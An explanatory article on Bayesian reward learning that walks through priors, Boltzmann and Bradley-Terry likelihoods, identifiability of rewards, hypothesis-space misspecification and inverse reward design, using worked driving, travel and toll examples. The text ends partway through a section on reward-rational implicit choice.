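# Keeping a posterior over human intent in reward learning, and what it costs to compute

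## What a distribution over reward functions is, and why one would keep it

Reward learning is machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does or chooses. Its output is a reward function, a rule that gives each state, action or answer a number for how much the person wants it. Engineers then train a robot or a language model to score well under that rule. Most systems keep a point estimate, the single reward function that fits the human data best. Bayesian reward learning keeps a probability distribution over many candidate reward functions, with more weight on those that explain the data better. The distribution takes more computation, but it shows how much uncertainty about the person's intent remains given the data.

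People use learned rewards because hand-written ones tend to leave things out. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might award +1 for any action that brings the speeds of two neighbouring cars closer together near the junction, and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This reward covers speed matching but not keeping a safe distance behind one car without cutting in too close ahead of the next, and each omission means another round of tuning. Recordings of real drivers on entry ramps already exist, and those drivers handle all of this at once.

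Point estimates of the reward function have worked well in practice. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list navigation in Google Maps and driving in heavy traffic among the successes, and note that this work generally learned only one reward function. They see two problems with learning only one. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, no matter how much of it is observed, and any real set of demonstrations is limited.

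### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s (the positions and speeds of the cars, say), and the agent takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function r gives a number r(s, a) at every step, and the return is the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones counting for less:

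r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

The quantity that matters most for inferring rewards is the optimal action value, or Q-value, which researchers write Q∗(s, a). It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and it satisfies

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value, over the next state s′, of the largest Q∗(s′, a′).

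Suppose a driver near the junction can brake or hold speed. Braking gives a reward of −1 now and opens a gap worth 3 one step later; holding speed gives 0 now and leads to a tighter gap worth 1. If γ = 0.9 and no further reward follows, braking has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 and holding speed has 0.9. Braking is better even though its immediate reward is lower. A learner (the program that does the inferring) therefore cannot tell what a person wants from single actions alone, and has to work out what each action leads to. Computing Q∗ or the best policy for a given reward function is the planning problem. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction, inferring the reward function from behaviour.

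Human data come mainly as demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. A demonstration is a record of states and the actions a person took in them. A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one option is better than another, where the options may be two answers from a language model or two stretches of robot behaviour.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

Write D for the human data and r for a candidate reward function. Bayes' rule gives

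P(r | D) = P(D | r) × P(r) / P(D).

P(r) is the prior, the probability of the candidate r before any data. P(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability that a person would behave or answer as observed if r were what they wanted. P(r | D) is the posterior, the probability of r given the data. P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

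The likelihood is a model of the human. For demonstrations the standard choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q∗(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q∗(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ available in state s and Q∗ is the optimal action value under r. A person of this kind usually picks the better action, and errs more often when the alternatives are close in value. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the person is: near zero the choices are random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. For a whole set of demonstrations the learner multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions.

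In the driver example with β = 1, the Q-values differ by 0.8, so the formula gives braking a probability of 0.69. Under a second candidate reward function, the driver is in a hurry and the penalty for braking is 3 instead of 1, so the Q-value of braking falls to −0.3 and its probability to 0.23. If the learner gives both candidates equal priors and then sees the driver brake, the posterior is 0.75 for the patient driver and 0.25 for the hurried one. With β = 5, the same observation would raise the posterior for the patient driver above 0.99, because the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how rational the learner assumes people to be.

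For comparisons the standard likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, states it for a language model that has produced two answers y and y′ to a prompt x:

P(y preferred to y′ | x, r) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The two likelihoods are closely related, since with only two actions the Boltzmann formula reduces to σ of β times the difference in Q-value. In practice they differ greatly, because Bradley–Terry needs only the rewards of the two options and no planning.

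Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way of fitting language models to human preferences, uses this likelihood without the rest of Bayes' rule. Developers train a single reward model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

### Three candidates worked by hand

A navigation assistant has seen a traveller choose between a motorway and a coast road, and it has three candidate reward functions. Under r₁, the traveller wants speed, and the motorway is worth 2 more than the coast road. Under r₂, the traveller values the two roads equally but gets badly seasick. Under r₃, the traveller wants scenery, and the motorway is worth 2 less than the coast road. Each candidate has a prior probability of 1/3.

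The traveller picks the motorway. Bradley–Terry gives that choice probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 under the three candidates. Each prior is one third, so dividing these numbers by their sum, 1.5, gives the posterior: 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. On the next trip the traveller picks the motorway again. The learner multiplies this posterior by the same likelihoods, rescales, and gets 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01.

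| Candidate | Motorway minus coast road | Chance of picking the motorway | Prior | After one choice | After two choices | Worth of the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁, wants speed | 2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.75 | +1 |
| r₂, indifferent, seasick | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −10 |
| r₃, wants scenery | −2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |

A short ferry crossing then becomes available, worth +1 under r₁, −10 under r₂ and 0 under r₃ relative to staying on the road. A system that kept only the most probable reward function, r₁, would book the ferry. A system that used the posterior mean would stay on the road, because the ferry's mean value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.24 × (−10) + 0.01 × 0, or about −1.66 before rounding the weights. The likely gain is only a slightly faster trip, so a one-in-four chance of a very bad crossing outweighs it.

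The most probable candidate was r₁ after one choice and after two, and it would still be r₁ after a hundred, so the point estimate doesn't reflect the certainty the learner gained from the second choice. The posterior mean does change. Its value for the ferry is slightly below zero after four identical choices and about +0.39 after the fifth. This is as much a weakness of the example as a strength, because nobody has asked the traveller about boats. Choices between roads can settle the ferry's value only because the list of candidates leaves out someone who wants speed but gets seasick, and who would choose the same roads as r₁.

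A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need to keep a distribution, because an agent that maximises the average of the three reward functions also turns down the ferry. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so averaging its value over the candidates gives the same number as evaluating it once under the averaged reward. The sceptic would conclude that the distribution is needed only to compute the mean and can then be discarded.

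The theorem covers only a learner that will never hear from the person again. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that one can average away uncertainty about the objective only if no more evidence can arrive. In the ferry example, an assistant that holds only the mean values the crossing at −1.66 and declines it. An assistant that holds the posterior can also calculate the value of asking the traveller. If the traveller answers truthfully, there is a 0.75 chance of learning that r₁ is right and gaining 1, and otherwise the assistant stays on the road and loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth up to about 0.75, minus the inconvenience of the question. The averaged reward function gives no way to calculate this value. It also omits the spread of outcomes, which matters to anyone who would rather guard against bad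 cases than maximise the average.

### Ignorance and noisy answers

The posterior represents only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves, here in the person's answers. For example, a traveller whose wants haven't changed may choose differently on another day. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the growing importance of the distinction to practical applications and their safety requirements. In practice, the two are distinguished by whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine learning researchers use the terms, says epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which a larger training set would reduce.

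The predicted answer alone cannot separate the two. Before any data, the assistant with three equally likely candidates gives the motorway a probability of 0.5. An assistant that knew for certain that r₂ was right would also say 0.5. The first should ask questions, and the second has nothing to gain from them. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition that tells them apart. Let p(r) be the chance that the traveller picks the motorway if r is the true reward function. Then

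total variance of the answer = variance of p(r) across the posterior + posterior average of p(r) × (1 − p(r)).

The first term is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the reward function, and the second is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the traveller's choices. For the assistant that is certain of r₂, the terms are 0 and 0.25. For the one with three equally likely candidates, they are 0.097 and 0.153. After two motorway choices they fall to 0.032 and 0.140, so the data have reduced the first term by two thirds and the second by less than a tenth. If r₁ is the true reward function, the first term will approach zero as the assistant sees more choices, but the second will settle at about 0.105, because a traveller who wants speed still takes the coast road 12% of the time.

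Models differ in how they separate noise in a person's answers from uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* adopts the common assumption that the person has a fixed reward function and only the answers are noisy, so any spread in the rewards is epistemic. Some other methods let the reward itself vary at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one random variable inside the model for ambiguity in the preference data and another over the final layer's weights for epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters when a learner uses the spread to decide what to ask, because a learner that treats noise as epistemic uncertainty will keep asking the same question of a person who is undecided.

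### Where the idea came from

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed for machine learning the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Control theorists had worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control. One motivation was scientific, since the rewards of humans and animals are hard to write down. Another was that a reward function transfers to new environments better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi explain that even a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward function behind it still applies.

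In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they called degeneracy. They chose the reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from inferior ones. This turned the task into a linear program, which can be solved efficiently, but it discarded the other reward functions in the set.

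Ramachandran and Amir kept the set of possible reward functions and put a probability distribution over it. Their method does not need a complete policy as input or an expert who never errs, and the prior can include outside knowledge about the task. They also showed that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the earlier algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero. But the posterior in these problems typically has several peaks, and they argued that its mean represents it better than the highest peak does.

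Russell later made uncertainty about the objective a design principle for AI in general. Slides from one of his talks, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2017), include the rule that a robot should be initially uncertain about human values. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, this is the second of three principles. The first is that the machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and the third is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Bajgar and colleagues read Bayesian IRL as a way to put these principles into practice, with the prior as the initial uncertainty and demonstrations as the behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* reports a proof that a robot has non-negative value to a human if it treats the human's payoff as unknown and learns about it while helping, but the proof needs assumptions about which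 rewards the prior covers and how the prior is biased.

In a talk at the AAAI conference, Daniel Brown, a roboticist at the University of Utah, divided the field's work into three tasks: maintaining uncertainty over human intent efficiently, optimising behaviour to be robust to that uncertainty, and querying people to reduce it (Brown, 2025, *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*). The second and third tasks need the output of the first, which requires heavy computation. Brown reports that earlier Bayesian methods would have taken days on imitation tasks with visual input, and that his own approach cut this to a few minutes.

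Three candidate reward functions fit in a table, but rewards are real numbers, so a realistic problem has infinitely many candidates and P(D) becomes an integral that almost never has an exact solution. When the data are demonstrations, scoring even one candidate can require solving a planning problem to find its Q-values, and a method that compares many candidates may have to solve one for each.

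## Choosing the candidate rewards and the prior

Designers describe a reward function by a set of numbers, its parameters, because no program can list infinitely many reward functions. Every setting of the parameters is one candidate. The set of candidates is the hypothesis space, and the prior spreads probability over it. Any reward function outside the space has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of data can raise that probability above zero.

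### Four hypothesis spaces

The most direct way to represent a reward is with one number per state. A 100 × 100 grid then needs 10,000 numbers, and a demonstration that crosses 50 squares gives little information about the other 9,950. This representation also leaves out preferences about actions, such as a driver's dislike of braking. Using one number per state-action pair would include them, but with four actions the grid would need 40,000 numbers.

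Robotics researchers more often use a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s),

where each feature φ measures one property of the state, and the learner infers only the d weights. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use three features for a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. Three weights then cover a continuous space of arm positions. They describe a feature list as the first few terms of an infinite series that could represent any objective. Cutting the series short makes inference tractable and limits what the robot can learn.

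A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer specifies how strongly the rewards of any two states correlate, usually giving similar states a stronger correlation, so evidence about one state's reward also informs the estimates for similar states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) applies this to demonstrations, and *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) to preferences. The learner has to infer a reward value for each state or option in the data, and the standard exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of values.

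Neural networks compute the reward from raw inputs such as images or text and can approximate almost any function of them, but they have thousands to billions of weights. Priors on those weights are also hard to interpret. A designer can express a belief about how much people dislike grass as a prior on one feature weight, but it is hard to tell what a bell curve on every weight of a network implies about grass.

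| Hypothesis space | Numbers to infer | What it can express | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per state | One for each state | Any preference about which states occur | Preferences about actions, or about history that the state doesn't record |
| Weighted sum of features | One for each feature | Trade-offs among the listed features | Anything that no feature measures |
| Gaussian process | One for each state or option in the data | A very wide range of functions | Little outright, but abrupt changes get very low probability |
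| Neural network | Thousands to billions of weights | Almost any function of the inputs | Anything that the inputs don't record |

The limit in the last row applies to all four spaces. If the state doesn't include the weather, no reward function in any of them can depend on it.

### Differences that data cannot settle

A large hypothesis space contains many candidate rewards that predict exactly the same human behaviour. If two candidates give every possible observation the same probability, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data is collected.

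Adding a constant to every reward is the simplest case. In a task that never ends, it raises the value of every action in a state equally and leaves every choice as it was. (In a task that can end early, a positive constant does matter, because it rewards staying in longer.) Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the best action unchanged. Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and changes the reward to

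r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, a loss that discounting reduces to γΦ(s′). These terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect.

In the junction example, braking had a reward of −1 and opened a gap with a reward of 3 one step later, for a Q-value of 1.7. If Φ is 2 for the state with the wide gap and 0 everywhere else, the reward for braking becomes −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 and the reward for the gap becomes 3 − 2 = 1. The Q-value is still 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7. Both candidates produce the same driving, but the first describes a driver who dislikes braking and badly wants the gap, and the second describes one who enjoys braking.

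In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what each kind of data cannot determine about the reward, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the human with a known β. In their results, a trajectory is a complete run of behaviour, and a fragment is any piece of one.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
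|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfectly optimal person | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal, including scaling and potential shaping |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments | Nothing, for transitions that can occur |
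| Error-free comparisons of any two fragments | Scale, and in some environments more |

All of these data except the fragment comparisons also leave open the rewards of transitions that the person can never reach. Comparing fragments resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping because fragments can end in different states, which exposes the differences in Φ. In the last two rows, a person who makes mistakes reveals more than one who makes none. This is because the error rate under the Boltzmann model depends on how far apart the options are, so it indicates the size of the difference, while error-free answers give only an order. The result depends on people's mistakes following this model, and Skalse and colleagues note that it fails for many other kinds of noise.

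Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the undetermined numbers directly. They study agents who receive a small bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable, which leads to a choice rule of the same exponential form. For any policy π of this kind, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces both:

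r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the expected value of v(s′),

where λ is the size of the bonus. The data fix π, but v is free. With 10 states and 4 actions the reward has 40 entries. The policy supplies 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add to 1, and 10 remain open however long the learner watches.

Cao and colleagues prove that policies from two environments can together determine the reward up to a constant, if the agents have the same reward and their transition probabilities or discount factors differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition using potentials. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the reward into the same shaped function. *Identifiability and generalizability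 from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments, and to experts in the same environment who differ only in their discount factors. In practice, the environments need to differ substantially, since Cao and colleagues warn that nearly identical ones magnify any error in the estimated policies.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will act in the same environment as the person. Skalse and colleagues show that most data sources determine enough to compute an optimal policy there. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because an order alone doesn't determine choices between gambles. The ambiguity can cause harm when the environment changes. Suppose the learner has stored the version in which braking itself earns 0.8, and on a busier road braking no longer opens a gap. The real driver would now hold speed, which is worth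 0.9, rather than brake, which is worth −0.1. The learned reward gives braking a value of 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7, so the car brakes unnecessarily.

Rewards that depend on the next state are even harder to infer from demonstrations. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of +10 and −10 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 0. Bajgar and colleagues point out that demonstrations inform a learner only about that average. In a new environment where the action always leads to the first state, the two candidates differ by 10. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward learned from such data could take any value.

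### Fixing the scale and the zero point

Scaling up the reward weights has the same effect on predicted choices as increasing β. For example, weights of (3, 4) with β = 1 predict the same choices as weights of (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5, so a learner that leaves both free can increase one and decrease the other without limit. Bobu and colleagues therefore restrict the weights to vectors of length one, which removes one dimension and makes β comparable across candidates. With this restriction, the learner cannot distinguish a person who cares little about the task from one who cares a lot but acts carelessly.

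The zero point also needs to be fixed, especially if the posterior will be used to measure uncertainty. Suppose two equally likely candidate reward functions score a language model's two answers to one prompt. One gives them 5 and 4, and the other gives them −3 and −4. Under both candidates, the first answer is better by exactly 1, but its reward has a standard deviation of 4. All of that spread comes from an offset that comparisons of answers to the same prompt can't determine, so a system that flagged answers with high reward variance would flag this one needlessly. Measuring the spread of reward differences instead avoids this problem.

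The offset can also change what an agent does. In an appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues consider a cautious agent that judges each action by its worst reward across samples from the posterior. Suppose action A beats action B by 10 in 99 of 100 samples and loses by 1 in the other. If the rewards in each sample are shifted so that B scores 0, A's worst case is −1 and the agent picks B. If they are shifted so that A scores 0, B's worst case is −10 and the agent picks A, even though the posterior is the same. They tried three reference points: the starting state, the average features from training, and a normalising term that reflects how much reward the environment offers overall. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity of their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

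### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* mainly considers a designer who writes a reward function by hand and forgets something. In its running example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths and to avoid grass. She tests it on maps with those terrains. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives straight through it.

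Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants. They call the written reward a proxy, and assume that a designer is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true reward. With reward weights w, the posterior after seeing the proxy w̃ is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

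Here φ(w̃) is the average feature total the robot would collect in the training environment if it planned with w̃, so w·φ(w̃) is how good that behaviour would be if w were what Alice wanted. β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ(w′)) over every proxy w′ she could have written. It stops the learner from favouring candidates under which all behaviour looks good, because such candidates don't explain why she wrote this particular proxy.

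Z(w) takes the most computation, because the designer could have written infinitely many proxies and finding φ(w′) for each means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first replaces the infinite collection with a finite random sample, plus the candidate w itself, which they found to help. The feature totals for the sampled proxies don't depend on w, so they can be computed once and reused, but the candidate's own term needs a new plan for each w. The second borrows the normalising term from inverse reinforcement learning, which sums over possible trajectories instead of possible proxies. In effect, the robot plans with Alice's proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations from her, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

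The lava example shows why the formula must include the training environment. No training map contains lava, so every φ has a zero in the lava position, and the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). The posterior over that weight therefore equals the prior, whatever proxy Alice wrote. If the prior gives −5, 0 and +5 equal probability, the posterior mean is 0, the same value her proxy gave lava by omission, and an agent that maximised the posterior mean would still drive through it. The posterior helps only if the agent plans for the possibility that the weight is −5, or if the designer's prior already favours negative weights for unfamiliar terrain.

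The Lavaland experiment used grid maps and an agent that planned for the worst case among posterior samples. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the agent touched lava. In the easiest condition, the agent had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. In both of these conditions, the agent reliably avoided lava, while an agent that followed the proxy literally often entered it.

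In the harder conditions, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. When the designer fitted a proxy directly to those numbers, the results were about as good as in the easy conditions. When she first trained a classifier for dirt, grass and target and put rewards on its output, every method did much worse. The agent that took the proxy literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The agent that treated the proxy as evidence had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's output. That output is a non-linear transformation of the numbers, so a matching sum was harder to find.

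*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method requires the learner to know the proxy, the options the designer chose from and the behaviour each would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran no tests with human designers, and they name the hypothesis space as a key weakness. For example, if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to the true reward. Their cautious agent also avoids good surprises, so it would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold.

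### When the right candidate is missing

The posterior probabilities of the candidate rewards always add up to 1, even if the true reward isn't among them. In that case, more data makes the learner more certain of whichever candidate predicts the data best.

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example takes the motorway on wet days and the coast road on dry days, and that 70% of days are wet. The learner again starts with equal priors on the same three candidate rewards, none of which depends on the weather.

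| Days observed | Motorway choices | r₁, wants speed | r₂, indifferent | r₃, wants scenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.58 | below 0.001 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.03 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| 200 | 140 | 0.001 | 0.999 | below 0.001 |

After 200 days the learner assigns a probability of almost 1 to the traveller not caring which road to take, although the traveller has had a firm preference every day. The posterior's spread doesn't reveal this error. If we add a fourth candidate, in which the traveller prefers the motorway by 2 in rain and the coast road by 2 otherwise, and give it a prior of one in a million, its posterior reaches 0.98 after 30 days, 21 of them wet. With a prior of zero, its posterior would stay at zero however much data the learner saw.

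Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, found the same problem in robots that learn from physical corrections. When a person pushes the arm to change something the robot has no feature for, the robot changes its weights on the features it does have. In their later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification*, the robot infers β together with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. If every candidate fits best with a low β, the person looks almost random under all of them, so something is probably missing from the candidates. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input.

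Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided the arm by hand. When they were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, one of the three features, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights a high β. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which there was no feature, the posterior spread almost evenly over the weights at the lowest β. But with a different starting position, some routes that avoided the body also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

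For corrections, which need an answer in near real time, they used a shortcut that estimates β from wasted effort. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in its features and compares it with the actual push. A large excess suggests the person wanted something other than that change. Another 12 people then corrected the robot during tasks, both with this estimate and with a fixed β. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the estimate led to significantly lower regret, a measure of how far the robot's final behaviour was from the target (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimate, but rated the two methods similarly on completing the task and understanding what they wanted. These ratings are consistent with a method that prevents wrong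 updates but doesn't supply the missing feature.

The traveller shows the limits of such a test. With β free, r₁ fits the 70% motorway record best at a β of about 0.42, which might mean a missing feature or simply an erratic person who likes speed. Bobu and colleagues expect this confusion to grow as hypothesis spaces become more expressive, because a richer space will contain something that explains almost any single input. Only a larger and more varied set of inputs would then reveal that no candidate explains them all. (The next section takes up the other source of poor fit, errors in the model of the human.)

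### Candidates and priors from language models

Someone still has to think of the missing feature. Language models encode much general knowledge of what people care about, and recent work uses them to supply candidates, starting points or priors.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write reward functions as code and an evolutionary search to improve them against expert demonstrations. They report accurate rewards on simulated robots, grid-world instructions and Android phone tasks. A person can read the code and notice what it leaves out, which is hard to do with a neural network. However, the result is a point estimate, so it doesn't show which other programs would fit the demonstrations equally well.

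*Language and Experience* (2025) keeps a posterior over programs. Each program describes a simple video game, including its rules and rewards, and the learner scores it by simulating play. The learner also uses written advice from other players as evidence, with a language model estimating how likely a speaker would be to give that advice if the program were true. These estimates don't model human speakers accurately, but the posterior depends only on how the likelihoods compare across programs.

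A model's first guess at the reward can also favour the wrong behaviour. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts with one reward function written by a language model and learns a correction to it from human preferences. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, this was the strongest of three starting points. On the simulated bodies of DM-Control, learning was slower than when it started from a simple reward for keeping the torso upright. For a walking task, the language model's function used the right quantities (forward speed, posture and height) but combined them so that the reward favoured not walking, and the correction first had to cancel this effect.

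*Agentic-Priors* (2026) gives a language model a description of the task and some facts about a user, and the model generates a Gaussian prior over that user's preference weights. An ordinary Bayesian learner then updates this prior with the user's choices. The paper's comparisons include an uninformed prior, a prior fitted to other people's survey answers, and a language model that predicts choices directly, without a Bayesian learner. Another version withholds the facts about the user, which separates the effect of task knowledge from the effect of inferences about the person.

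A Gaussian prior gives every setting of the weights some probability, so enough choices can correct a bad guess. The more confident the guess, the more choices this takes. Suppose a weight is really −1, the language model's guess of +1 is the prior mean, and each choice is as informative as one measurement of the weight with a standard deviation of 2. The posterior mean then reaches zero after about 16 choices if the prior standard deviation is 0.5, and after about 400 if it is 0.1. The Gaussian covers only the weights of features already on the list, so a preference that no feature measures still has a prior probability of zero.

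## Choosing a model of how behaviour reveals the reward

Human data affect the posterior only through the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) notes that Bayesian IRL works with many models of the human, from near-perfect rationality to systematic bias, and that changing the model changes only the likelihood. The same behaviour can therefore support very different conclusions about the reward, and a learner with the wrong model can be confident in the wrong reward even if it computes its posterior exactly.

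### The same ten choices at three values of β

Suppose the motorway now charges a toll that changes daily, and the learner wants to know the amount v that the traveller would pay to avoid the free coast road. The traveller takes the motorway with probability σ(β(v − toll)). The true values are v = £6 and β = 0.5, so the traveller pays about 73% of the time when the toll is £4 and 27% of the time when it is £8.

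Over ten days the toll takes each whole-pound value from £1 to £10. The traveller pays at £1, £2, £3, £4, £6, £7 and £9, and takes the coast road at £5, £8 and £10. Seven or more motorway trips would happen about one time in five, so this sample is only slightly unlucky. The learner starts with a flat prior on v between £0 and £20.

| Assumed β | 90% interval for v | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, five times too high | £6.50 to £8.50 | £2.00 |
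| 0.5, correct | £5.40 to £10.90 | £5.50 |
| 0.1, five times too low | £3.70 to £19.10 | £15.40 |

If β is too high, the learner treats almost every choice as deliberate and gives a probability of only about 1% to v being £6 or less, even though the calculation contains no mistake. If β is too low, the posterior interval is almost as wide as the prior's, which runs from £1 to £19, so the learner has gained very little information from the ten choices.

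The wrong β also shifts the estimate of v. The most probable v is about £8 when β is 0.5 and about £14 when β is 0.1, because someone who chooses almost at random and still takes the motorway seven times in ten must value it highly. More data would narrow the interval but would not correct the error. With β held at 0.1 and unlimited days at these tolls, the posterior would concentrate around £7.20.

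*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes the coefficient as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose optimal actions. A designer who sets it by hand also decides how much each demonstration narrows the posterior.

### Inferring β along with the reward

A learner can instead treat β as another unknown. Bobu and colleagues did this, and took a low β as a sign of a missing feature. Suppose the learner gives the values 0.1, 0.5 and 2.5 equal prior probability. The posterior then depends on which tolls the traveller paid, as well as how many. A person with a β of 2.5 would almost never refuse the motorway at £5 and then pay £9 for it, so the posterior probability of that value drops below 0.001. The posterior probability is 0.59 for a β of 0.1 and 0.41 for 0.5.

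Averaged over β, the 90% interval for v runs from about £4.50 to £18.50. The learner has ruled out the overconfident reading, but it can't tell from ten choices whether the traveller is somewhat or very careless. Inferring β therefore requires more data to reach the same precision, in addition to more computation.

How much computation the learner needs depends on where β enters the model. In the Boltzmann formula, β multiplies optimal action values that don't depend on β. Once the learner has solved the planning problem for a candidate reward, it can reuse those values for every β and redo only the sum over actions. If the model instead gives the person a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, changing the size of that bonus changes the planning problem, so the learner has to solve it again for each size. If the model treats whole trajectories as the options, the learner has to recompute the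 sum over trajectories for each β.

The learner also needs a fixed scale for the reward, as before. In the toll example, the model sets this scale by counting one pound as one unit of reward.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

People reveal what they want in many ways besides demonstrations and comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put these into one likelihood by treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options C. A grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, so that a reward function can score it:

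P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

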